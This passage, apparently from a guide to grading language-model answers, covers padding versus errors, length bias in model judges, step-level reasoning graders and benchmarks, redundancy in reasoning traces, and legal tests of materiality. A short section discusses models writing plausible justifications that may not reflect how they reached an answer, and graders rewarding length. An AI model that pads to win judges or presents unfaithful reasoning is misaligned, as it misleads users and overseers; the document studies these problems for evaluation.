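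| Only claims relevant to the decision | 11 ÷ 12 = 92% | 12 ÷ 12 = 100% |

The last row separates the answers best because the £700 penalty is the only error left. It also gives answer A a higher score than it had with padding. The result no longer includes the founding year, the aside about savings rates or B's three false details. These are still false, and a bank that published either answer would want to know about them, so the filter should move such errors to a separate line.

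### Telling wordy answers from wrong ones

Many question-answering tests compare the model's answer with a reference answer and mark it right or wrong. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, replace the two marks with eight classes. Three of them cover fully correct answers: the same words as the reference, the same meaning in other words, and a different answer that is also right. The other five, from better to worse, are:

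- correct, with true and relevant additions
- partly correct
- correct, with a false or unsupported addition
- wrong in some other way
- contradicting the reference or the question

If the request is to name three cities in Europe, an answer that also describes where they are belongs in the first of these classes. An answer that names only two cities is partly correct, and one that includes a city from another continent contains a false addition. The order of the classes implies that a few extra words do less damage than a missing part of the answer, although Yotkova and colleagues let users swap neighbouring classes.

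They then built an automatic score called CAP and tested whether it respects the order. A program turns the reference and the model's answer into full statements, and a second program estimates whether each statement implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. In each direction,

D = P(implies) + 0.30 × P(neither)

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference to answer) + 0.15 × D(answer to reference)

CAP tends to score wordy correct answers below partial ones. In an idealised case, a correct answer with additions implies the reference, but the reference doesn't imply the additions, so CAP is 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.41. A partial answer follows from the reference but doesn't imply all of it, so CAP is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.90. In the published results, CAP scored the wordy correct answer above the partial one in only 16% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Across all eight classes, however,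 it ordered 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 61% for the next best metric.

True additions are also hard to tell from false ones when the grader has only a reference answer, because the reference usually mentions neither. CAP ranked the answer with true additions higher in 69% of pairs. The five older metrics did so in only 28% to 42%, so they tended to rank the answer with false additions higher. A grader has to check extra material against outside evidence to know whether it is harmless.

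People labelled about 1,000 answers from each of three models. GPT-4o gave 219 correct answers with additions, and 6 of them contained a false or unsupported addition. The same was true of 7 of 121 such answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16 of 241 from Qwen3-8B. Most extra material was therefore accurate on these short questions from school and university tests. An answer is more likely to contain a false addition the more additions it has. If each addition had a 97% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 20 of them would have a 54% chance of containing no false ones.

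The classes suit short answers better than long ones because each answer gets a single label. Three background details about a bank would put Answer B in the class for false additions, below an answer that gave half of the right advice.

### Whether longer answers are less accurate

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, precision fell from 98.1% in the shortest to 96.9% in the longest. The automatic checker agreed with human labels on 89% of claims, so the exact error rates are uncertain, but the same checker graded every length.

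A longer text also contains more claims, so even a small decline in precision can mean many more false claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has eight to nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one, and the additional 400 words have a precision of about 89.5%.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. To test whether early errors lead to later ones, they falsified the first sentence of each biography, for instance by changing a date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision after the first sentence was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the model continued from the original. They also tested whether models lose track when they have already written a lot. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words of other text or more than 400.

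The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. To test this, the experiment compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split between two. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each topic filled a whole answer and 88.3% when they shared one. The other pairs of topics showed similar gaps. A 100-word biography of an Indian judge was mostly sound, but the 200-word version added a 2009 promotion that the evidence did not support.

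This suggests that a model filling space is likely to produce errors if it tries to add details on a subject it has exhausted, whereas repeating itself produces padding that is dull but adds no new errors.

The result on early errors may not apply beyond biographies. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also finds that models are more accurate early in an answer, but in its tests the correctness of the earlier text strongly affected what came next. Corrupting that text hurt more than correcting it helped. The two results could differ because little in a biography depends on the date of birth, whereas each figure in a calculation may depend on the one before.

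Models may also write more because they are unsure. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, told them to be as concise as possible, and counted any longer response as verbose. Averaged over five sets of questions, the share of verbose responses ranged from 13.6% for Llama-3-70B to 74.2% for Mistral-7B. Some responses repeated the question, and others listed several possible answers or stayed vague. For example, one model described the size of a dataset as very large instead of giving the correct answer, 3,029.

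In the set with the widest gap, verbose responses contained the right answer's words 27.6 percentage points less often than concise ones, even though a longer response has more chances to include them. The models' measured uncertainty was also higher for verbose responses. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test covers only very short answers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model pads a page of advice.

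The length of an answer can sometimes help identify errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length detected hallucinations about as well as more complicated methods, and sometimes better. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length was also a strong signal on competition mathematics, but it transferred to other tests less well than any other signal in the study. In *KAIO* (2025), a set of hard questions in Korean, most models showed no detectable link between length and correctness, but GPT-5's correct answers were longer, averaging 8,807 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 5,532 for its wrong answers. A length threshold that works for one model and one kind of question may penalise careful answers elsewhere.

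### What happens when users demand brevity

If padding were always separate from the useful content, an instruction to be brief would remove it without lowering quality. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) comes fairly close to that result. Its method cut the output of three small models by 47.6%, while the average quality score fell from 8.42 to 8.04. Most of the reduction came from asking for a concise answer, which cut the output by 45.3%. A cruder version, which stopped the model without safeguards, cut off 59.3% of the answers partway through.

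*BenchOverflow* (2026), a test of prompts that make models write too much, found a clearer loss from reminding models to be concise. Several models gave fewer fully correct answers and more partly correct ones, seemingly because they cut supporting detail along with the excess.

False premises are a harder test, because correcting one takes more words than accepting it. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions, some based on satire and misinformation. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. A model that accepts the premise can simply name a country, and one named Italy and invented details about a secret agreement. A good reply has to explain that there is no such plan. Instructions to answer briefly significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the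 17 models, by up to 20%.

Other evidence suggests that large models get some problems wrong because they write too much. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared 31 models on 1,485 test problems and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. When Hakim told large models to keep their answers short (under 50 words for mathematics), their accuracy on these problems rose by 26 points, while small models' accuracy fell by 3.

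But the gain applies to only 115 problems, less than 8% of the total, which Hakim chose because large models had done badly on them. The result doesn't show how brevity would affect the rest. Even among the 115, the large models' disadvantage did not shrink on reading-comprehension questions, which may require the model to combine several sentences. When Hakim asked for answers with no reasoning, both large and small models became less accurate.

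Telling a model to be brief changes how it arrives at its answer, while the deletion test only shortens an existing answer. For anything that needs working or a correction, it is therefore safer to let the model write at length and cut the answer afterwards.

### Length and model graders

When the grader is a language model, padding can raise the score even if nobody counts claims. Zhao and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues, which found that models acting as judges favour longer responses. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues, in which models sometimes preferred the wordier of two answers of similar quality. They also cite an exception, in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when judging faithfulness and coverage. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the task.

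Length-controlled scoring tries to remove the effect after the judge has compared pairs of answers. A simple version fits this formula to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers X to Y) = σ(q + b × tanh(d ÷ s))

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. q is the difference in quality between the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the typical size of such differences (their standard deviation), and b is how strongly length sways the judge. The function tanh levels off, so an enormous answer gains little more than a very long one. After estimating q and b, the evaluator sets d to zero and reports σ(q), the expected share of comparisons X would win if the answers were equally long. AlpacaEval, a public ranking of chat models, uses a fuller version that also accounts for the difficulty of each question.

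Suppose two models are equally good, so q = 0, but X's answers are longer by one standard deviation and b is 0.8. X then wins σ(0.8 × 0.76) = 65% of comparisons. Setting d to zero gives 50%, the correct result for equally good models.

The correction treats all length alike. If X writes more because it includes a warning that Y leaves out, the correction may include part of the warning's value in b and remove it from the score. A builder who has run the deletion test can avoid some of this by counting only padding words in d.

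It is less clear whether the newest judges still prefer longer answers. Yotkova and colleagues list verbosity among the known biases of model judges, but the work they cite for it dates from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since. To test a judge directly, a builder can add the five padding claims back to the edited version of answer B from the previous section and ask the judge to compare the two versions in both orders, then repeat this with many other answers. Since the padding adds nothing the reader needs, a judge that prefers the padded versions more than half the time is rewarding length.

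### Length, style and human readers

Padding might hide an error, or it might slow readers down enough for them to notice it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers from GPT-5. In seven of the answers, they had planted a wrong conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, which makes the conclusion a logical error. The participants judged whether each answer was correct.

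| Length of answer | Wrong answers judged correctly | 95% interval | Correct answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% |

Readers caught the error most often at medium length, but the evidence for an ideal length is weak. The intervals overlap, and with seven wrong answers split among three lengths, each figure is based on only a few problems, some of which may have been easier. The longest answer had 150 words, so the experiment doesn't show how readers do with a full page. The effect of correctness is much clearer, since at every length people were better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones.

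An answer's style can affect how credible people find it, even when the content stays the same. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar at Penn State University in which 477 people put a question to what they believed was a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible.

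Some participants could also check the assistant's information. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to verify the information, which nearly half did when checking was optional.

The experiment varied manner rather than length, so it is not direct evidence about long answers, but it does show a gap in the deletion test. A friendly opening such as "Great question, I can see why you're thinking about this" contains no answer, reason or warning, so a grader would label it as padding. The opening is still harmful if it makes a reader more willing to believe that ginger cures cancer.

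### When padding stops being harmless

A builder can test whether padding is harmless by running the deletion test on readers as well as on the text. One group reads the full answer, another reads the version without padding, and both say what they would do and how sure they are. If their decisions and confidence are about the same, the padding only wastes time. If readers of the full answer more often miss a warning or accept a false figure, the padding is harmful even if it is all true.

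Such a test needs more people than Friedman and colleagues had. If padding lowered the share of readers who catch an error from 54% to 31%, the builder would need about 70 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller effect would require more readers.

The same padding may be harmless in one answer and harmful in another. Suppose answers A and B both include an accurate paragraph about the bank's branches. A user who recognises the details may trust the rest of the answer more, which makes them more likely to follow good advice in B, but more likely to believe in the £700 penalty and lose £451 in A. A grader therefore can't judge whether the paragraph is harmless without knowing whether the answer also contains a materially misleading claim. Padding should stay out of the error count, but a report should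 give its share separately for answers with and without such a claim.

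## Finding errors in the reasoning steps

An answer can contain only true statements and still argue badly. A grader therefore checks each reasoning step against what it draws on, usually the user's facts and the earlier steps, to decide whether the step follows and whether the argument needs it. In the savings example, "£600 over six months is £100 a month" follows, but the advice doesn't need it. Answer A's remark that the bank must pay low interest because it charges for early withdrawal doesn't follow, and the advice doesn't need it either.

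### Cutting the text into steps

Checking reasoning step by step requires deciding where each step ends. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, suggest splitting at line breaks or full stops, or at labels such as "Step 1:" if the model writes them. The long reasoning that recent models write before answering rarely has labels. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, split it at blank lines and before words such as "So", "Wait" and "However", then merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before. When they tried minimum lengths from 6 to 24 words, their estimates of redundancy differed by less than one percentage point.

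Large steps, like large claims, are hard to label when only part of them is right. Very small steps can look useless because each contributes little. A reasonable rule is that each step contains one conclusion and any reason the text gives for it.

### Scoring validity and redundancy

Xia and colleagues' metric, ReasonEval, scores both questions. A model reads the problem and the solution, then gives each step three probabilities that add up to 1. "Positive" means that the step is correct and helps to solve the problem, "neutral" that it is correct but makes no progress, and "negative" that it is incorrect. For each step,

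validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

The whole chain of steps takes the lowest validity and the highest redundancy of any step in it.

Suppose answer B shows its working in four steps, and the model assigns these invented probabilities:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six months of card interest is £600 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
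| 2. The savings would earn £100 in that time | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 3. £600 over six months is £100 a month | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 4. With the £49 penalty, repaying now gains £451 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Whole chain | | | | 0.92 | 0.85 |

ReasonEval's usual thresholds are 0.5 for validity and 0.15 for redundancy, so this chain passes as valid but contains a redundant step. If step 4 got the subtraction wrong and its validity dropped to 0.10, the chain's validity would also drop to 0.10 and the chain would fail. The average validity of the four steps would still be 0.75, which would pass.

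Xia and colleagues report that the minimum beat two kinds of average at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. The size of its lead is doubtful, because the published figures for the minimum and the ordinary average are identical to figures given elsewhere in the paper for different measurements. Using the minimum still makes sense, because a calculation with one wrong line gives a wrong result however many other lines are right.

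The minimum step score works less well for long chains. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of valid steps, independently of one another. A sound 4-step chain then passes 96% of the time, a 50-step chain 61% and a 100-step chain 37%. To pass 95% of sound 100-step chains, the grader could wrongly flag at most about one valid step in 2,000.

Repeated grading adds to the problem. One test in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) runs the grader several times and rejects a proof if any run flags any step. With the same 1% error rate per step, a sound 20-step proof would pass all eight of eight runs 20% of the time. Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes on the same steps, so they would reject fewer sound proofs than this, but a builder should still measure false alarms separately for short and long chains.

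Taking the maximum redundancy also loses information, since an answer with one useless step in a hundred gets the same score as an answer with a hundred useless steps. The share of steps above the redundancy threshold is more informative.

### Models that grade steps

A *process reward model* is a model trained to score each step of a solution. The name comes from using these scores to reward good steps when training other models. ReasonEval was trained on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 mathematical solutions.

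Because human labels are expensive, some developers label steps automatically by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that this measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it would score well because it gives the right answer, 1/4. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically produced labels scored very low at locating errors.

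General language models can grade steps too. Three benchmarks test both kinds of grader on mathematics:

| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | School to olympiad level, mostly with one short answer | Easier, with one short answer | 80 recent competition problems, mostly open-ended |
| Solutions | Written by open-weight models | Correct solutions with errors planted by a model | Written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
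| Labels | Experts mark the first wrong step, if any | Every step, machine-made and checked by people | Experts label every step |

Planted errors take little work to produce and their locations are known, but they may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. Hard2Verify avoids this problem, though it took more than 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions.

ProcessBench's score, as *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) sets it out, combines two rates. Let e be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the first wrong step, and c the share of sound solutions in which it flags nothing. Then

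F1 = 2ec ÷ (e + c)

Hard2Verify uses the same formula for its task of finding the first error, while PRMBench has its own overall score. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, has the newest full results for PRMBench and ProcessBench, although most of the general models included are old.

| Grader | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | – | 58.0 | 2.5 |
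| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 57.5 | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 | – |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | – | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| GPRM-14B, a process reward model | 74.6 | 75.8 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 69.7 |

A good ProcessBench score is weak evidence that a grader will do well on harder material. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter process reward model scores less than half as high on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench, and Llama loses nearly all of its score. Llama's average accuracy over sound and flawed solutions was 49.4%, but its F1 was only 2.5. Together, these figures imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and located the error in about 1% of the flawed ones, which the average alone would hide. This is consistent with Pandit and colleagues' finding that weak graders mark almost every step as correct.

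Locating an error is also harder than noticing one. GPT-5 scored 89.5 on Hard2Verify at deciding whether a whole solution was correct, but 69.7 at identifying the first wrong step. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer but small models on a sample of 600 PRMBench items. The models labelled 70% to 82% of steps correctly and found the first error in 58% to 66% of solutions. Giving them the correct final answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

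Graders sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scored graders of advanced proofs twice, once on the verdict alone and once on whether the explanation and the location of the error also matched an expert's. The average score was 9 points lower on the stricter test, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached only 65.1. A builder who needs to know which step failed should therefore also test whether the grader locates errors correctly.

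Errors may be easier to find in mathematics than in the work of *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions, such as searching or running code. Agents' records mix reasoning with events. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.2-Chat judged 74.8% of an agent's steps correctly but found the first error only 61.1% of the time. In *CatchBench* (August 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified the decisive mistake in about half of failed runs. The test showed them at most 1,500 characters of each step, so missing text may explain some of the mistakes they missed.

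### Valid steps that nobody needed

Graders trained to find mistakes often approve steps that are true but useless. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) inserted five kinds of useless step into solutions to school mathematics problems. They made exact repeats by rule and had GPT-4o write the rest. Of 120 GPT-4o steps checked by hand, most were valid but made no progress, as intended.

The table shows the percentage of inserted steps that each grader kept, so lower is better. CAID, Lee and Yu's own method, looks for steps that resemble the previous one, have little to do with the question, use many words for little information, or barely change the meaning of the text so far.

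| Inserted step | ReasonEval 34B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | CAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 78% | 84% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 73% | 89% | 2% |
| One step cut into tiny ones | 76% | 91% | 20% |
| Circular reasoning | 38% | 87% | 2% |
| True but irrelevant | 3% | 90% | 16% |
| Original steps kept | 91–96% | 95–96% | 48–58% |

The Qwen model judges whether a step is correct, so accepting a repeated true statement is not an error by that standard. ReasonEval keeps about three-quarters of repeats and paraphrases, even though it has a redundancy score. CAID catches nearly all of them, but it also flags about half of the original human-written steps. In 98.5% of those cases, it recommends shortening the step rather than deleting it.

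When Lee and Yu simply deleted steps that seemed to make little progress, a model working from the remaining text lost 5.38 points of accuracy. Selective shortening cut the working on these problems by 31%, while accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.1%. Deleting half the steps at random lowered it to 66.7%. Some steps that seem to add nothing evidently connect the ones that do, so a grader should check whether the argument still works without a step before calling it redundant.

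### Whether later checking is waste

Zhai and colleagues measure redundancy across a model's whole working. They take a solution with N steps and a correct answer, cut it off after each step in turn, and force the model to answer at once. If k is the smallest number of opening steps that produces the right answer, then

redundancy = 1 − k ÷ N

In one problem, log x² is defined for x < a or x > b, and the task is to find a + b. The first of DeepSeek-R1's 86 steps established that x can be any value except 0, so a, b and their sum are all 0. The other 85 steps (98.8%) rederived this result in various ways or covered the logarithm's base and other possible readings of the question. By contrast, the model needed all 45 of its steps on a base-conversion problem.

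Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four models and two sets of problems. The range was only 31% to 60% when GPT-4o mini read the shortened working instead, since a model can often finish from a hint that wouldn't be enough for another reader. The difference was largest for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the harder set, where redundancy was 91% with the model itself as the reader and 31% with GPT-4o mini.

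The measure identifies steps the model could have done without, given that its answer was right, but writing those steps wasn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model's first result is right on 90 problems out of 100, and a check corrects 5 of the 10 wrong results without changing any right ones, which halves the error rate. The measure would still count the check as redundant in 90 of the 95 solutions that end up correct, because those were already correct before it. In the logarithm problem, asking whether the question meant something else was a sensible precaution, but deriving the same result a dozen times is harder to defend.

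A model's reasoning steps also don't necessarily show when it has reached the right answer. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This shortened the working by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats an intermediate figure before the last calculation.

They also offer a proof that training causes the excess. In their mathematical model, each attempt at progress succeeds with probability p, a problem needs K successes, and the reward depends only on getting them. They conclude that no strategy with a finite average length can be the best one. But the proof wrongly assumes that the number of attempts is independent of their outcomes. A model that can detect its successes could stop as soon as it had K of them, and this strategy would always succeed, after K ÷ p attempts on average. The conclusion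 holds only for a model that can't detect when it has finished, and for such a model further attempts are useful. This error doesn't affect the measured percentages, which don't depend on the proof.

*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests checking more directly, by tracking whether a model changes its answer after first stating one. The model can keep a right answer, replace it with a wrong one, correct a wrong one, or move from one wrong answer to another. Checking improves accuracy if the model corrects wrong answers more often than it replaces right ones. In the paper's tests, smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 often changed right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones, while Gemini 3 Pro rarely did either.

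Checking a step can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, an older model was asked for the angle of a point directly above the origin and correctly found 90°. It then decided that 90° was outside the permitted range of 0° to 360° and ended with 450°.

### Corrected errors, dead ends and errors that spread

Suppose a model works out the penalty as £493, then corrects it to £49 because 90 days' interest can't exceed the £200 that the account pays in a year. Taking the minimum step score, as ReasonEval does, would still fail the chain because it contains the wrong step. If the mistake appears only in the working and nothing later uses it, the grader should label it "corrected" and leave it out of the error count. A correction in the finished answer needs more care, since a reader who skims may see only the £493.

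Dead ends are harder to label because only some are redundant. If a model tries one method, gives it up and solves the problem another way, the abandoned steps contribute nothing. But if the user has three options, showing that one is impossible is part of the argument for the others. *ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) excluded difficult problems from its step-labelling exercise because exploration that looks redundant in them may still help the model reach the solution.

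A grader that judges each step without seeing the later ones can mistake a detour for an error. Zhang and colleagues, who trained GPRM, found that such a grader flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, and that showing it the rest of the solution cut this to 15.7%. However, a grader that sees the solution reach the right answer may accept an invalid step. Including cases like 16/64, where cancelling the 6s happens to give the correct 1/4, in the test set would help check whether this happens.

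If an error isn't corrected, later steps are based on it. Suppose the £493 stays. The model then calculates that repaying now gains £600 − £100 − £493 = £7, converts this to about £1 a month, and advises the user not to bother. These three steps follow correctly from one wrong calculation.

Hard2Verify counts all four steps as wrong. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of scientific and logical reasoning, asks only for the earliest error, because it is hard to say whether a step that relies on a wrong one is itself wrong. Counting all four makes one mistake look like four, but stopping at the earliest error would miss an unrelated mistake later on. A builder can avoid both problems by counting *root errors*, which are steps whose mistake doesn't come from an earlier step, and reporting the number of affected steps separately. The example has one root error and three affected steps.

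An error may not become visible until after the step that caused it. The figure of £493 looks plausible until a later sentence compares it with the account's yearly interest, and a grader may then blame that later sentence. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it gives the next step a sound basis. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method splits that part of the text into smaller pieces and checks again. It then compares the candidate errors to find the one that best explains the failure.

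### Tracing what the conclusion depends on

How much an error matters depends on what else in the reasoning relies on it. Li and colleagues turn a model's reasoning into a graph, with routes that skip repetitions, corrected errors, successful checks and abandoned attempts. They then look for the shortest route that GPT-5 judges sufficient to derive the answer. When they gave these shortened arguments back to the original models, the models kept their answers 95.1% of the time.

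By this measure, 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's steps and 78% of DeepSeek-R1's were unnecessary. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the measure doesn't count unnecessary text within a step, and Gemini's steps are much longer, averaging about 390 tokens to DeepSeek's 29 (average length divided by average number of steps).

A grader can apply the same idea by hand, working backwards:

1. Write down the conclusion that the user will act on.
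2. List the steps and claims that it uses directly, then those that they use, until only the user's own facts and outside claims remain.
3. If the text later corrects an item on the list, replace the item with its correction.
4. Read the list without the rest of the text. If it doesn't lead to the conclusion, look for a missing item or record a gap.
5. Ask whether each listed step follows from the items it uses, taking those items as true.

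In answer A, the advice to wait depends on the figure of −£200 for repaying now, which is calculated from £600 of card interest, £100 of savings interest and the £700 penalty. Every step on the list follows from the items it uses, but one of the claims is false. The bad inference about savings rates isn't on the list because nothing uses it. The report on A should therefore show no logical errors among the steps that support the advice, one logical error elsewhere, and one false claim that the advice depends on. A would probably fail on ReasonEval's minimum score because of the bad inference, and might pass if an editor deleted that sentence.

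Sometimes an answer supports its conclusion with two separate calculations, such as adding up the interest and comparing what the user would own after six months. An error in one doesn't affect the other. The grader should still record the error and note that the conclusion holds without that calculation.

An invalid step on the list, such as "debt is always bad", counts as an error even if the conclusion is true. Xia and colleagues estimated how often solutions to competition mathematics problems reached the right answer despite a wrong step. Among correct answers from two 13-billion-parameter models, people found wrong steps in 28% and 29%. More accurate models didn't always have lower rates. One model answered 31.0% of problems correctly and another 18.7%, but about 17% of the correct answers from each contained wrong steps. These models are several generations old, so the rates don't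 describe current ones.

### What a formal proof checker settles

In some subjects a program can check every step. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, with a checker that accepts a proof only if each line follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If Lean accepts a proof and no part of it was assumed without proof, the grader doesn't need to check the steps.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. A proof about whole numbers doesn't answer a question about all numbers, and a theorem whose conditions contradict each other is true but useless. Lean also can't check whether a premise about the world is correct. Given a penalty of £700, it would confirm that repaying now leaves the user £200 worse off, whether or not the £700 figure was right. It also accepts valid but redundant steps.

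Most answers contain no formal proof, and translating an argument into Lean can be difficult. In *FormalProofBench* (March 2026), the best model tested produced formally verified proofs for 33.5% of graduate-level problems, which later models have surpassed. A person or a model still has to grade ordinary written proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) first checks that results cited from earlier work match their sources, then asks GPT-5.5 for three separate verdicts on the proof. It also cites another benchmark whose model grader agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs. That grader had a correct proof to compare with, which users asking new questions don't have.

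### Whether the working shows how the model reached its answer

The methods so far assess the written reasoning, which may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. A model produces each word through internal calculations that the text doesn't show, so it can reach an answer early and then write a plausible justification. Some providers also show a summary instead of the full reasoning.

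Zhai and colleagues' results are consistent with models settling on answers early. In six of their eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the correct solutions. They didn't test the models without any steps, so some of those answers may have needed no written working. Lee and Yu cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which models often kept their answers after the researchers cut or altered the working.

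Other results show that models do use what they write. Random deletion did serious damage in Lee and Yu's experiment. Nie and colleagues scored each step by how strongly certain internal components drew on it while the model wrote its final solution to hard competition problems. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% of steps made little difference to accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring 30% reduced it.

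A builder can test whether a particular answer depends on a written step by changing that step and letting the model continue. If the builder changes the card interest in the working from £600 to £60, repaying now would lose the user £89, so the advice should change. If the model still says to repay, either it didn't use the figure or it corrected it without saying so. The written argument still needs grading in both cases because the user will rely on it. But a high score for that argument is weak evidence that the model will reason the same way about the next user's savings.

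## Deciding whether a claim is materially misleading

Tracing what a conclusion depends on will turn up most of the claims that could hurt the reader, but it doesn't separate dangerous errors from trivial ones. If answer A had put the penalty at £52 instead of £49 and advised repaying, its advice would have rested on a false figure and still have been right. A statement that the argument never uses can also sway someone who skims. The grader therefore has to consider what the reader would do, in four steps:

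1. Name the decision and the person who has to make it.
2. Write down what a reasonable reader would believe after reading the whole answer.
3. Compare that belief with the truth.
4. Ask whether the difference could change the decision.

Step 2 comes before step 3 because people who already know the truth find it hard to imagine being fooled. If possible, someone who hasn't checked the facts should write the belief down. The belief should be specific, such as "repaying now would leave me £200 worse off", because "withdrawing is expensive" is too vague to check against the facts.

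### Tests from law and accounting

Companies can't disclose everything, so courts, regulators and accountants have had to define which facts matter. The best-known definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's shareholders had received a document recommending that they approve the sale of the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of its voting shares. One shareholder sued, arguing that the document left out material facts. For instance, it reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal but left out unfavourable information in the bank's later letter.

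A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court set a stricter test, requiring a "substantial likelihood" that such a shareholder *would* consider it important when voting. But it did not require proof that the fact would have changed the vote.

For example, if an answer wrongly gave the savings penalty as £480, repaying now would still come out ahead, but only by £20, and many people wouldn't bother for that. The false figure is material because it would affect the user's thinking, even though it doesn't change which option comes out ahead.

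The stricter word "would" guards against the opposite problem, excessive disclosure. The Court feared that a low threshold would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A metric that penalises every omitted fact that might matter to someone could have the same effect on a model. Training on it will reward answers full of caveats, and readers will have to search through more padding to find important warnings.

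In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had publicly denied merger talks, the same court applied the test to events that may never happen. Whether such an event is material depends on how likely it is and how much difference it would make. By that reasoning, an answer about a drug could leave out a mild headache that affects one patient in twenty, but perhaps not a fatal reaction that affects one in ten thousand.

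Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 statement on deception in advertising and sales, a deceptive statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The Commission presumes that some claims are material, including those about safety and cost. When an advertisement targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it. It also warns that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, since a reasonable person may read only the headline. Similarly, a correction in the last paragraph of a long answer may not make up for wrong advice at the start.

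Auditors have to consider errors together as well as one by one. Suppose an answer puts the card interest at £450 instead of £600, the lost savings interest at £250 instead of £100, and the penalty at £219 instead of £49. With any one of these errors, repaying the card would still be at least £280 better than not repaying it, but with all three it would appear £19 worse. An auditor who tested each error separately would pass all three and miss the bad advice.

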